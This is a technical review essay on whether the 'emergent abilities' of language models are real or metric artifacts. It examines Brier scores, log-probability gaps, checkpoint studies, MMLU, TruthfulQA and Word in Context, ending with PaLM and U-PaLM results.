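BLEU is steeper than edit distance but much less steep than exact match. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, BLEU goes from 0.18 to 0.41 to 0.77, while exact match on a 20-token answer goes from almost zero to 0.0008 to 0.12. BLEU can exaggerate a jump, but it can't stay flat while $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7. It can stay flat when $p$ is low. At $p = 0.1$, only one four-token sequence in 10,000 is correct, and a small test may have none, which makes the whole score zero.

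The appendices therefore weaken Wei's result but don't overturn it. Neither simulation covers BLEURT, and nobody in this exchange showed a continuous score rising smoothly on those three tasks.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested multiple-choice tasks more directly. They took the tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped and replotted the same models' performance with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

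They explain the difference by comparing multiple-choice accuracy to a step function. That is right for a single question, where accuracy goes from 0 to 1 when the correct option starts to score higher than the others. But a test averages over many questions, which don't all switch at the same scale.

Suppose that on a two-option test, the differences between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options are normally distributed across questions. If the average difference is a tenth of the standard deviation, accuracy is 54%. At a quarter it is 60%, and at a half it is 69%. Because accuracy is averaged over questions, it starts rising as soon as the average difference does, so there is no long flat stretch where the model improves but its score doesn't.

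A short test can still hide progress, because it takes about 625 questions to tell 54% accuracy from 50% at two standard errors, and the BIG-bench task on logical arguments has 32. Accuracy also stays flat if the model improves only on questions it still gets wrong, for example by ranking the correct option second instead of fourth. But accuracy that stays at chance on a long multiple-choice test is much better evidence of ignorance than exact-match accuracy that stays at zero.

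If accuracy is fairly sensitive to knowledge, it is odd that LaMDA's Brier score improved steadily while its accuracy stayed flat. Wei and colleagues had found the likely reason a year earlier.

### Cross-entropy on six LaMDA tasks

Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA. Three required written answers (modified arithmetic, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, and word unscrambling), and three were multiple-choice. On all six, models of up to 27 billion parameters, or about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, scored close to chance on the ordinary metric, but their loss still fell with size.

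The kink that Wei later stressed in the transliteration results also appears, as an "elbow", on the other two written tasks. The loss starts improving faster at the scale where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. A scoring rule can't produce that bend, because the loss doesn't depend on whether an answer crosses a threshold. So on these three tasks the small models were improving, and the rate of improvement also changed.

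On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options rose together, and accuracy climbed substantially only once they separated.

The average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options can rise together, even though the probabilities of the options add up to 1 and one can't rise unless another falls. A probability close to zero has a very large negative logarithm, so a few such values greatly lower the average, and the larger LaMDA models gave fewer of them.

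### Lower loss without more knowledge

A model that only guesses can improve its Brier score and its loss simply by becoming less confident. The table shows how far this can go on a two-option test, with three models that know nothing about the task and two that know something. The first model puts 0.95 on an option it picks at random and is right half the time, so its Brier score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.95)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.05)^2 \approx 0.45,$$

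and its loss is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.95 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.05 \approx 1.52$. The third model gives each option 0.5 and breaks its ties at random. The gap in the last column is the average log-probability of the correct option minus that of the wrong one.

| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Brier score | Loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on a random option | 50% | 0.45 | 1.52 | 0 |
| 0.80 on a random option | 50% | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0 |
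| 0.50 on each option | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 on a favourite that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 0.36 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| 0.55 on a favourite that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

If the first three rows were successive sizes of one model family, the Brier score and the loss would both improve smoothly even though the models learned nothing. The fourth model has learned more than the third but scores worse on both because it is overconfident.

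The Brier score works this way because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. A model with no information about which option is right does best by giving them equal probabilities. On a two-option test with the correct answers evenly split, such a model can't get an expected Brier score below 0.25 or an expected loss below 0.69. If a model's score improves only as far as this baseline, the improvement could come entirely from better calibration. A score clearly below the baseline shows that the model has some information about the answers, though if the answers aren't evenly split, it may only have learned which one is more common.

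The baseline Brier score for guessing depends on the number of options and on the formula. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test in which models state an answer and their confidence in it, uses a baseline of 0.1875 for a guesser who gives 25% confidence on four-option questions. The same guesser gets 0.5625 if the score is the squared error on the correct option alone, and 0.75 if it is the sum of the squared errors on all four options. Brier scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

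Schaeffer and colleagues showed that LaMDA's jumps disappear under the Brier score, but they didn't separate the correct options from the incorrect ones. On the three multiple-choice tasks where Wei and colleagues did separate them, much of the early improvement in loss was the kind shown in the first three rows of the table. The Brier score can improve in the same way, so a smooth Brier curve doesn't show that small LaMDA models were learning these tasks. On those three tasks, the flat stretch in accuracy looks more like a real lack of ability than a metric artifact.

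### Which continuous quantity to plot

The best continuous quantity for a multiple-choice task is the gap between the correct and incorrect options. For $n$ questions with $k$ options each, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log p_{t,\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\log p_{t,j}\right).$$

If a model's probabilities are unrelated to the correct answers, $G$ is zero on average, however confident the model is. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 across the options doesn't change $G$, because the scaling factor cancels in the subtraction.

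The gap $G$ can grow because a model that already knows something becomes more confident, even if it is right no more often. The models in the last two rows of the table are right equally often, but the gap of the more confident one is about 15 times as large. Dividing $G$ by its standard deviation across questions removes most of this effect and gives about 0.2 for both models. With more than two options, it also helps to plot the gap between the correct option and the most probable wrong one, because the model is right when that gap is positive.

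Rylan Schaeffer, the first author of the mirage paper, found a related problem with the Brier score a year later. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked its training compute across a family. On the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they got these results:

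- With the log-probability of the correct answer, before any rescaling, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
- When they rescaled the probabilities so that the available options added up to 1, the share fell to about 40%.
- Converting the rescaled probabilities into Brier scores made almost no difference.
- Converting them into accuracy lowered the correlations further.

The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The large loss of predictability comes from including the wrong options in the score, whether the score is continuous or discrete. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that using the Brier score is not enough to restore predictability, and that a forecast of accuracy also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

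The unscaled probability of the correct answer follows compute most closely, but it can rise because a model is getting better at recognising what any answer should look like. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* has evidence that this matters. On BIG-bench's Persian questions, and to a lesser extent on arithmetic, a score based on unscaled probabilities was smoother than one based on rescaled probabilities, but less closely related to accuracy. The gap between right and wrong answers is harder to extrapolate than the unscaled probability, but it measures whether the model can tell them apart.

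### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average can also be flat because performance is rising on some questions and falling on others. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo of National Taiwan University, documents this pattern on six tasks with reported emergent abilities. Five came from BIG-bench, and the sixth was MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. They tested 56 models from about 20 families.

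Wu and Lo measured performance with what they call the Target-Conditioned Brier Score:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of questions and $\hat{p}_t$ is the probability of the correct option after rescaling. Higher is better, with a maximum of 0, and a model that gives four options equal probability scores −0.56. Unlike the usual Brier score, it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

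For each task, they identified by eye the training compute at which accuracy began to climb: about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs for MMLU, $6 \times 10^{22}$ for arithmetic and $2 \times 10^{23}$ for the Persian questions. They rated each question's difficulty by the average score of all models below that threshold. Then they sorted the questions into ten groups of equal size, or about 1,400 per group for MMLU's 14,042 questions.

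Performance on the easiest questions rose and then fell with scale (an inverted U) before improving steadily. On the hardest questions, it fell and then rose (U-shaped scaling). Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat. Performance on the easy questions began to improve again at about the threshold, and from then on both groups raised the average.

Wu and Lo suggest a different cause for each curve. They compare the curve for easy questions to deep double descent, in which larger networks first overfit their training data and then generalise better as they grow further. For the hard questions, they suggest that models first learn a simpler task that leads to the wrong answer, such as ignoring a negation. One of their examples is an MMLU question about where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold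 gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18, and 0.29 to the option that would be right without the negation. But they also gave 0.29 to another wrong option, "cold to hot ever", so ignoring the negation can't fully explain these probabilities.

The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions raises a bigger problem, because the same small models both define the difficulty groups and supply the left-hand side of the curves. Suppose that three models know nothing about a two-option test and choose their favourite options at random. The small and large models give their favourite a probability of 0.6, and the medium one gives it 0.9. Because the medium model's errors vary most, they determine which questions look easy. An even split into easy and hard questions then puts every question the medium model guessed right in the easy half. The average probability of the correct option is 0.5,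 0.9 and 0.5 on the easy half, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 on the hard half. The curves form an inverted U and a U that average to a flat 0.5, even though no model knows anything about the test.

Some of Wu and Lo's examples fit this account. They list twelve MMLU questions with the probabilities from three Pythia models, which share the same training text. The average probability of the top-ranked option is 0.44 for the 70-million-parameter model, 0.57 for the 160-million one and 0.33 for the 1-billion one. On a question about what is made from cacao seeds, the three models assigned chocolate 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. The 1-billion-parameter model spread its probability more evenly on all twelve questions, so its low figure for chocolate need not mean that it lost knowledge. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how much of the overall pattern comes from sorting.

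Wu and Lo also applied the same method to three tasks without emergent abilities, including the ARC science questions. They found no U shapes, and most groups improved steadily, which is evidence against the idea that sorting always creates the pattern. But sorting would distort those tasks less, because small models already know some of the answers, so the difficulty ratings reflect more than luck. On both the arithmetic and the Persian questions, the stretches of falling performance disappeared when Wu and Lo used unscaled probabilities, which suggests that the declines depended on the scaling.

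A cleaner test would rate question difficulty with one set of small models and plot the curves with another. If the U shapes remained, the flat average would be hiding two real, opposite trends. If they shrank towards chance, sorting the questions by difficulty would have created most of the pattern.

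## MMLU and TruthfulQA: curves drawn through few model sizes

Wu and Lo studied the flat stretch on MMLU with 56 models. It was first reported from only a few models per family, with wide gaps between the sizes.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions from practice exams and textbooks, on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt shows up to five solved questions and ends with "Answer:". The model's choice is whichever of A, B, C and D gets the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25%. Of the four GPT-3 models then on sale, the three smaller ones scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%.

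DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla families followed the same pattern. In both, models with about 7 billion parameters scored at chance. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 67.5%, about seven points higher than the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which therefore scored roughly 60%.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. In the scores Wei and colleagues plotted, no GPT-3 model beat chance. Gopher models stayed at chance until the 280-billion-parameter one, which scored more than 20 points above chance.

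### What a 39-fold gap hides

The problem with the MMLU curves is the wide spacing between model sizes. Gopher has a 39-fold gap, from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters, which covers 5.3 doublings. Noise in the scores isn't the problem, because with about 14,000 test questions, the standard error near chance is less than 0.4 percentage points.

Two different curves pass through every Gopher point on the plot. If accuracy rose steadily from 25% to 60% across the gap, it gained 6.6 points with each doubling in size, and a 70-billion-parameter Gopher would have scored about 47%. If accuracy stayed at chance up to 200 billion parameters and then rose sharply to 60%, the same model would have scored 25%.

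The points do rule out a single straight line. Accuracy was flat from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, about four doublings, so it must have started rising somewhere after that. We can't tell from these models how sharply the curve bent.

The gap between the two largest Chinchilla models is tenfold. The same gap for GPT-3 is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues took the three smaller models to have 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which makes the gap 13-fold. Lin and colleagues, who used the same OpenAI service, give the smaller sizes that Schaeffer's team listed in the arithmetic tests, which would make it 26-fold. Points from one model family can't fill a gap in another, because the training recipes differ.

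Wei and colleagues thought the MMLU result could mean that answering knowledge questions on many subjects requires a model above a certain size. Hendrycks and colleagues already had evidence against a fixed minimum size, from their tests of UnifiedQA, a family of models given extra training on other question-answering datasets. Its 11-billion-parameter version scored 48.9%, more than GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters, and even its 60-million-parameter version scored 29.3%.

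### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

Part of the flat line came from the answer format. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored three Chinchilla models on MMLU both by the probability of the answer's letter and by the probability of its text.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
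| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but couldn't pick the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with a synthetic test that required no knowledge, only picking the option that matched a given token. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance. In that model, they found attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that focus on the correct letter and copy it to the output. They suspect that smaller models lack this skill because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the skill is hard to learn.

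The format doesn't explain the whole rise, because accuracy still more than doubled between 7 and 70 billion parameters when it was scored by answer text. There is still no model between those sizes, so we can't tell where the rise happened.

### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, filled in the missing points by training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) about every 43 billion tokens, which gives roughly 60 to 70 points per model. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models shared the same mix of text, tokenizer and basic architecture.

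They tested the models on six English tasks and six similar Chinese ones, covering trivia, predicting the next event, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and math word problems. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss, the cross-entropy loss on the training text. Points from models of different sizes fell on the same curve, though on most tasks they didn't when the scores were plotted against compute.

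On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the word problems in both languages), all three large models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The 28 smaller models, which had seen less text, never got clearly above chance on any of these four. With dozens of points per model, the MMLU curve is flat, then bends and climbs gradually, whereas a plot with a 39-fold gap suggests a vertical jump.

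The answer format can't fully explain this threshold. Scores on RACE, a reading test with the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, improved from the start. The word problems have no answer letters, yet scores on them rose above chance at about the same loss as on MMLU.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. As with LaMDA, a model could improve this much without knowing any of the answers. From these results, they claim that the tipping point remains when the metric changes.

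They make a similar argument about the LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted in the mirage paper. The Brier scores there looked too low to be ordinary sums over the options, so Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer's team divided them by the number of options $k$. An evenly spread guess would then score

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right),$$

which is 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five. Against those baselines, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If Du's assumption about the scoring is right, the smooth curves were mostly smooth improvements towards knowing nothing.

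A threshold in the loss can be converted into a threshold in model size. With the amount of training text fixed, the loss follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the floor and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below $\eta$, it appears in models larger than

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Because $\alpha$ is small, a small error in $\eta$ causes a large error in model size. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 and no floor, a model must be about 1.8 times as large to reach a threshold of 2.1 as to reach 2.2.

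The value 2.2 also applies only to Du's own models, because the loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer. Du and colleagues found that loss predicted scores across sizes in two outside families, LLaMA and Pythia, but they couldn't check the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU, and LLaMA's developers released no checkpoints. More fundamentally, Du and colleagues found the threshold only by training models that crossed it. Someone who had only the 28 smaller models could not have forecast when MMLU scores would rise.

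### Newer checkpoint studies

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the idea that loss matters more than size. In it, models of several sizes learned to recall sequences from earlier in the prompt. The larger models needed fewer training examples, but models of every size acquired one part of the skill at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly above 0.1, except that in one test the smallest model improved at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. Since two parts of one skill had different thresholds, there is little reason to expect new abilities to share a threshold just because four of Du's tasks did.

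A more recent set of checkpoints covers almost exactly the range of scores that Gopher's curve skipped. *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives MMLU scores for 54 checkpoints of one model, from 40 billion to 4.19 trillion training tokens, on a subset of 1,425 questions. The first five checkpoints averaged 26.4%. The average rose to 48.3% around 1 trillion tokens and 56.9% around 2.5 trillion, and the last five checkpoints averaged 59.5%. The model passed through intermediate scores on its way from near chance to near Gopher's score, and most of the gain came early. However, the checkpoints differ in the amount of training text rather than in model size, so they can't show how models of different sizes would have scored.

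*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) raises a different problem with sparse curves. It compares many training runs of models that had some MMLU data in their training mix. The runs' MMLU results fell into a better and a worse cluster, even under a continuous loss. In some cases the clusters appeared in the continuous loss but not in accuracy. The runs' pretraining losses formed a single cluster, so two runs with similar pretraining losses could have quite different MMLU scores.

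This finding is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Du's result, in which pretraining loss determines the score. It may not carry over to models trained without MMLU data. If it does, each point on the Gopher curve is one draw from a wide distribution, and a second training run at the same size might have produced a different score.

### Why the wrong options matter

Even with dense checkpoints, accuracy on a multiple-choice test is hard to extrapolate, because it depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. If the model spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts 0.5 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

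When four options have probabilities that sum to 1, the correct one always ranks first if its probability is above 0.5 and never does if it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the rest. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this dependence. If a model gives the correct option 0.4 on every question and splits the rest evenly, its accuracy is 100%. A larger model might also give the correct option 0.4 on every question, but give 0.5 to one tempting wrong option on half of them. Its accuracy would be 50%, even though the average probability of the correct option is the same.

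Schaeffer and colleagues chose model families with many sizes or checkpoints. Pythia alone provided eight sizes with eight checkpoints each. On the ARC questions, the correlation with compute weakened at each step from log-probability to accuracy. This pattern held at least 82% of the time across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations.

The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased. But even when the correct option had the same probability on different questions, the probabilities of wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. A forecaster would therefore need a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit such trends well enough to extrapolate them.

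### TruthfulQA's selected questions

TruthfulQA questions have tempting wrong answers, so a larger model might well give more probability to the wrong option. Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods, false statements that are likely in the training text because people often repeat them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a vague answer about glass reflecting light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

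Lin and colleagues also tried their initial questions on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing them on the model.

This kind of filtering lowers the target model's score more than any other model's. Suppose two models each answer 40% of a set of questions correctly, and their successes are unrelated. If a researcher discards every question the first model gets right, the first model scores zero on the rest, while the second still scores 40%.

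The effect appears in the GPT-3 results. Human judges scored the truth of each written answer from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues report the average scores for all questions and for the unfiltered ones, and the filtered averages can be calculated from these. From the smallest model to the largest, the averages were 0.38, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.28 on the unfiltered questions and about 0.29, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.14 on the filtered ones. The overall drop between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters therefore comes entirely from the filtered questions.

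Selection doesn't explain the whole decline, because scores on the unfiltered questions also fell between the smallest model and the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Scores also fell from 0.38 at 125 million parameters to 0.29 at 6 billion in GPT-Neo/J, a similar model family that was trained on different data and wasn't used in the filtering.

The definition of truthfulness accounts for more of it. An answer counts as true if it contains no false statements, so "No comment" and irrelevant remarks count as true. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The table gives percentages for GPT-3, and the last column is the share of informative answers that were true.

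| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | True, among informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 20 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 19 |

GPT-3's informative answers were right about a fifth of the time at every model size. The larger models scored worse mainly because they avoided the question less often. On this version of the test, the curve looks more like a failure to improve than a loss of truthfulness.

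In TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, a model can't raise its score by writing something irrelevant. The score is the total probability the model gives to the true reference answers, divided by the total it gives to all the reference answers, true and false. This score is continuous, so a cutoff can't have produced the trend. Larger models still did worse, with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J about 12 points below the 125-million-parameter model in its family, and no model clearly beat random guessing.

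Lin and colleagues also turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and the larger models did better on these controls. This is good evidence that the larger models had learned the misconceptions and weren't just confused by the wording.

### Later scores on TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models to their paper. On the multiple-choice version, the largest models in the Gopher, InstructGPT (OpenAI) and Anthropic series improved slowly with size. A straight line through InstructGPT's scores would reach only 48% at $10^{20}$ parameters, compared with 95% for a human. Lin and colleagues don't trust that extrapolation, because they had only three data points per model.

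This slow rise looks very different from the jump of more than 20 points that Wei and colleagues describe for Gopher. One likely reason is that Wei's plot shows scores with solved examples in the prompt, while Lin and colleagues designed the test to be taken without any. They suspected that examples would make models look more truthful than they are.

Training seems to have mattered more than size. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, larger versions scored lower than smaller ones, as with GPT-3. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, scored best of the newer models on written answers but still did much worse than people.

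Scores from today's chat models are weak evidence about the original curve. Developers train these models to follow instructions and avoid common errors, and TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so both may be in the training data. A high score could mean that a model avoids misconceptions in general or that it has learned the answers to these 817 questions. In 2021, Lin and colleagues also warned that a strong score wouldn't show that a model is truthful in a specialised field. The best test now would be new questions of the same kind, written after the model's training cutoff and not filtered against any model.

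## Word in Context: chance accuracy up to the 540B model

The largest Gopher model beat chance on both MMLU and TruthfulQA. But on Word in Context (WiC), even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the models' design was the cause.

Each WiC question gives two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word means the same thing in both. In one example from *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018), the word is "bed". The first sentence mentions rubbish on the bed of a river and the second a glass of water next to someone's bed, so the answer is no. In another, "window" describes both extra time to catch thieves and a dry spell for mowing the lawn, so the answer is yes. Half the answers are yes, so chance accuracy is 50%.

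The sentences come from dictionary-like resources, mainly WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words with example uses. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were too similar. People who answered without a dictionary got 80% right on the remaining pairs and 57% on a sample of the removed pairs.

WiC isn't especially hard for models trained on labelled examples. BERT, a much smaller Google model, reached 69.6% after extra training on the task, and the best such system at the time of GPT-3 reached 76.1%. Even a crude method that averages the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) in each sentence and answers yes if the two averages are similar enough got 58.7%.

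### GPT-3 at 50%

The largest GPT-3 model, with 32 solved examples in its prompt, scored 49.4% on the 1,400 test questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that OpenAI's researchers tried several phrasings and none worked well. In Wei and colleagues' plot of results with a single solved example, both GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance up to their largest models, at about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs.

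GPT-3 did better on the development set, a separate batch of 638 questions for trying things out, where it scored about 55% with several solved examples. A guesser's score on 638 questions has a standard error of two percentage points, so 55% is 2.5 standard errors above chance, and a guesser would score that high about once in 170 tries. But OpenAI tested eight model sizes with no examples, one example and several. If all 24 results were guesses, at least one would be this high about 13% of the time, and any extra prompt phrasings would raise that figure. The gain didn't carry over to the test set, where GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about four standard errors below 55%. Wei and colleagues add that the development-set gain didn't seem to come from scale.

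The scores without solved examples are stranger, because the seven smaller GPT-3 models all got 0% on the development set. A model that picks one of the two labels at random, or always picks the same one, gets about half the questions right. To get all 638 wrong by choosing between yes and no, a model would have to know every answer. A problem with the answer format or the scoring is a much more likely cause, so these zeros don't show whether the models could tell word senses apart.

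A model can also score 50% and still have some knowledge of the task. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 whenever the two meanings match and 0.8 whenever they don't. It answers yes every time and scores 50%, although its probabilities separate the two kinds of pair perfectly. Correcting for a model's general preference for one label is a known way to improve prompted scores, which Wei and colleagues mention. Their check with a continuous metric covered six BIG-bench tasks but not WiC, so the flat line for GPT-3 is based only on accuracy.

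### The left-to-right explanation

GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so what it computes at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. On a WiC question, it has to represent the target word in the first sentence before it processes the second. A bidirectional model such as BERT can use the text on both sides of a word.

OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that require comparing two passages, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. They offered its left-to-right design as a "possible explanation" and suggested training a bidirectional model of the same size. They also warned that scaling up any similar language model might eventually run into the limits of its training objective, or could already be doing so.

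The explanation was plausible, but the paper's own results gave some reason to doubt it. On RTE, a two-way test of whether one sentence implies another, only the largest GPT-3 model was convincingly better than guessing. With solved examples in its prompt, it reached 69.0%, close to the 71.7% that BERT got after extra training on the task. On the hardest round of ANLI, a similar three-way test, the smaller models stayed near chance, while the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best known system. A left-to-right model can still look back at the first sentence while it reads the second, and on these two tasks that was evidently enough for a large model to beat chance.

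Testing the explanation would have required training two models on the same text with the same compute, one in each design. OpenAI had only one design, so its flat curve couldn't show that the design was the cause.

### PaLM with and without bidirectional attention

Google's PaLM models also process text from left to right. The 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times the compute of GPT-3, beat chance on WiC. Wei and colleagues use this as a historical example of scale overturning a negative result. PaLM's result refutes the strong version of OpenAI's explanation, that a left-to-right model can't do the task.

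PaLM 540B's above-chance accuracy is weaker evidence that scale caused the improvement. Only PaLM beat chance, and only at 540B parameters, almost nine times the size of the next smaller PaLM model. PaLM also differed from the other model families in its training data and tokenizer.

Better evidence comes from an appendix to *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022). They made a model called U-PaLM by briefly continuing PaLM's training on text from the same source, with a new mix of exercises. In half of the exercises, the model had to continue a passage from its start, and in the other half it had to fill in short or long gaps. During this extra training, the model could use attention in both directions over its input, as OpenAI's researchers had proposed. For the largest model, the extra training used 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.16% more compute.

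Tay and colleagues did this starting from three checkpoints of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM and tested all six models on WiC without giving them solved examples. The compute figures below are the final model's compute, scaled in proportion to the number of training tokens.

| Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | PaLM 540B | U-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 50.8% | 52.2% |
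| 329 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 53.8% | 58.0% |
| 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 59.1% | 62.2% |

The first PaLM checkpoint used slightly more compute than Chinchilla and was still at chance. It had PaLM's data, tokenizer and all 540 billion parameters, so none of these was enough by itself. The later checkpoints differ only in having trained on more text, and their accuracy rose by about four points with each doubling of that text. If Tay and colleagues used the 638 development questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so 53.8% is borderline and 59.1% is clearly above chance. Accuracy seems to climb gradually from somewhere near $10^{24}$ FLOPs, more compute than any model in the GPT-3 or Chinchilla families used.

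PaLM's accuracy improved only a little. Its final score of 59.1% is about what the crude word-vector method got, though that method used labelled questions to tune its cutoff and PaLM had none.

The U-PaLM column shows the closest thing to the experiment that OpenAI's researchers asked for. U-PaLM beat PaLM at all three checkpoints, by 1.4, 4.2 and 3.1 points. U-PaLM's extra training tokens can't explain those gains, because more than doubling the training text between the last two checkpoints added only 5.3 points. So OpenAI's researchers may have been partly right that a left-to-right model is at a disadvantage on this task. But at Chinchilla's level of compute, U-PaLM's 52.2% is still within the range expected from guessing.

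The test doesn't isolate the effect of attention direction, because Tay and colleagues changed the training tasks at the same time. They also didn't run a control that gave PaLM the same amount of extra left-to-right training. A bidirectional model trained from scratch might do better than one that switched to bidirectional attention for the last 0.16% of its training.

### Better scores without a larger model

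Tay and colleagues also tested U-PaLM on 21 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM either improved only at 540 billion parameters or was still close to chance at that size. One was "navigate", in which the model must say whether a person who follows a list of turns and steps ends up where they started. Wei and colleagues had listed navigate among the tasks on which no model beat chance. The largest PaLM scored 55.3%, and U-PaLM at the same size scored 67.0%. According to Tay and colleagues, even the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM did better on navigate than the largest PaLM.

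U-PaLM did better than PaLM on 19 of the 21 tasks, averaging 67.7% against PaLM's 64.3%. On a task about spotting sarcasm, the score rose from 69.1% to 86.1%. U-PaLM did worse on a task about logical sequences and one about English proverbs.

Choosing tasks because a model did badly on them exaggerates later gains, since some of the low scores will have been due to bad luck. That can't explain all of U-PaLM's improvement. The average also rose, from PaLM's 66.5 to 69.4, on a broader set of 26 standard language tests that Tay and colleagues didn't pick for PaLM's low scores. U-PaLM made from the middle checkpoint averaged 66.2, nearly matching the final PaLM with less than half its compute.

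Tay and colleagues attribute the navigate result to bidirectional attention and the new exercises, because following a path seems to need information from the whole input. Their reasoning is similar to OpenAI's explanation for WiC and has the same weakness. They didn't train a version with only one of the two changes, so the experiment shows that the recipe mattered but not which part of it did.

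The same is true across model families. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models on 14 BIG-bench tasks, including understanding metaphors, guessing a film from emoji, answering questions in Persian and solving logic grid puzzles. All 14 are among the 42 tasks that Wei and colleagues list as emerging only with PaLM, so for a third of that list, the first model to succeed had used less compute than GPT-3.

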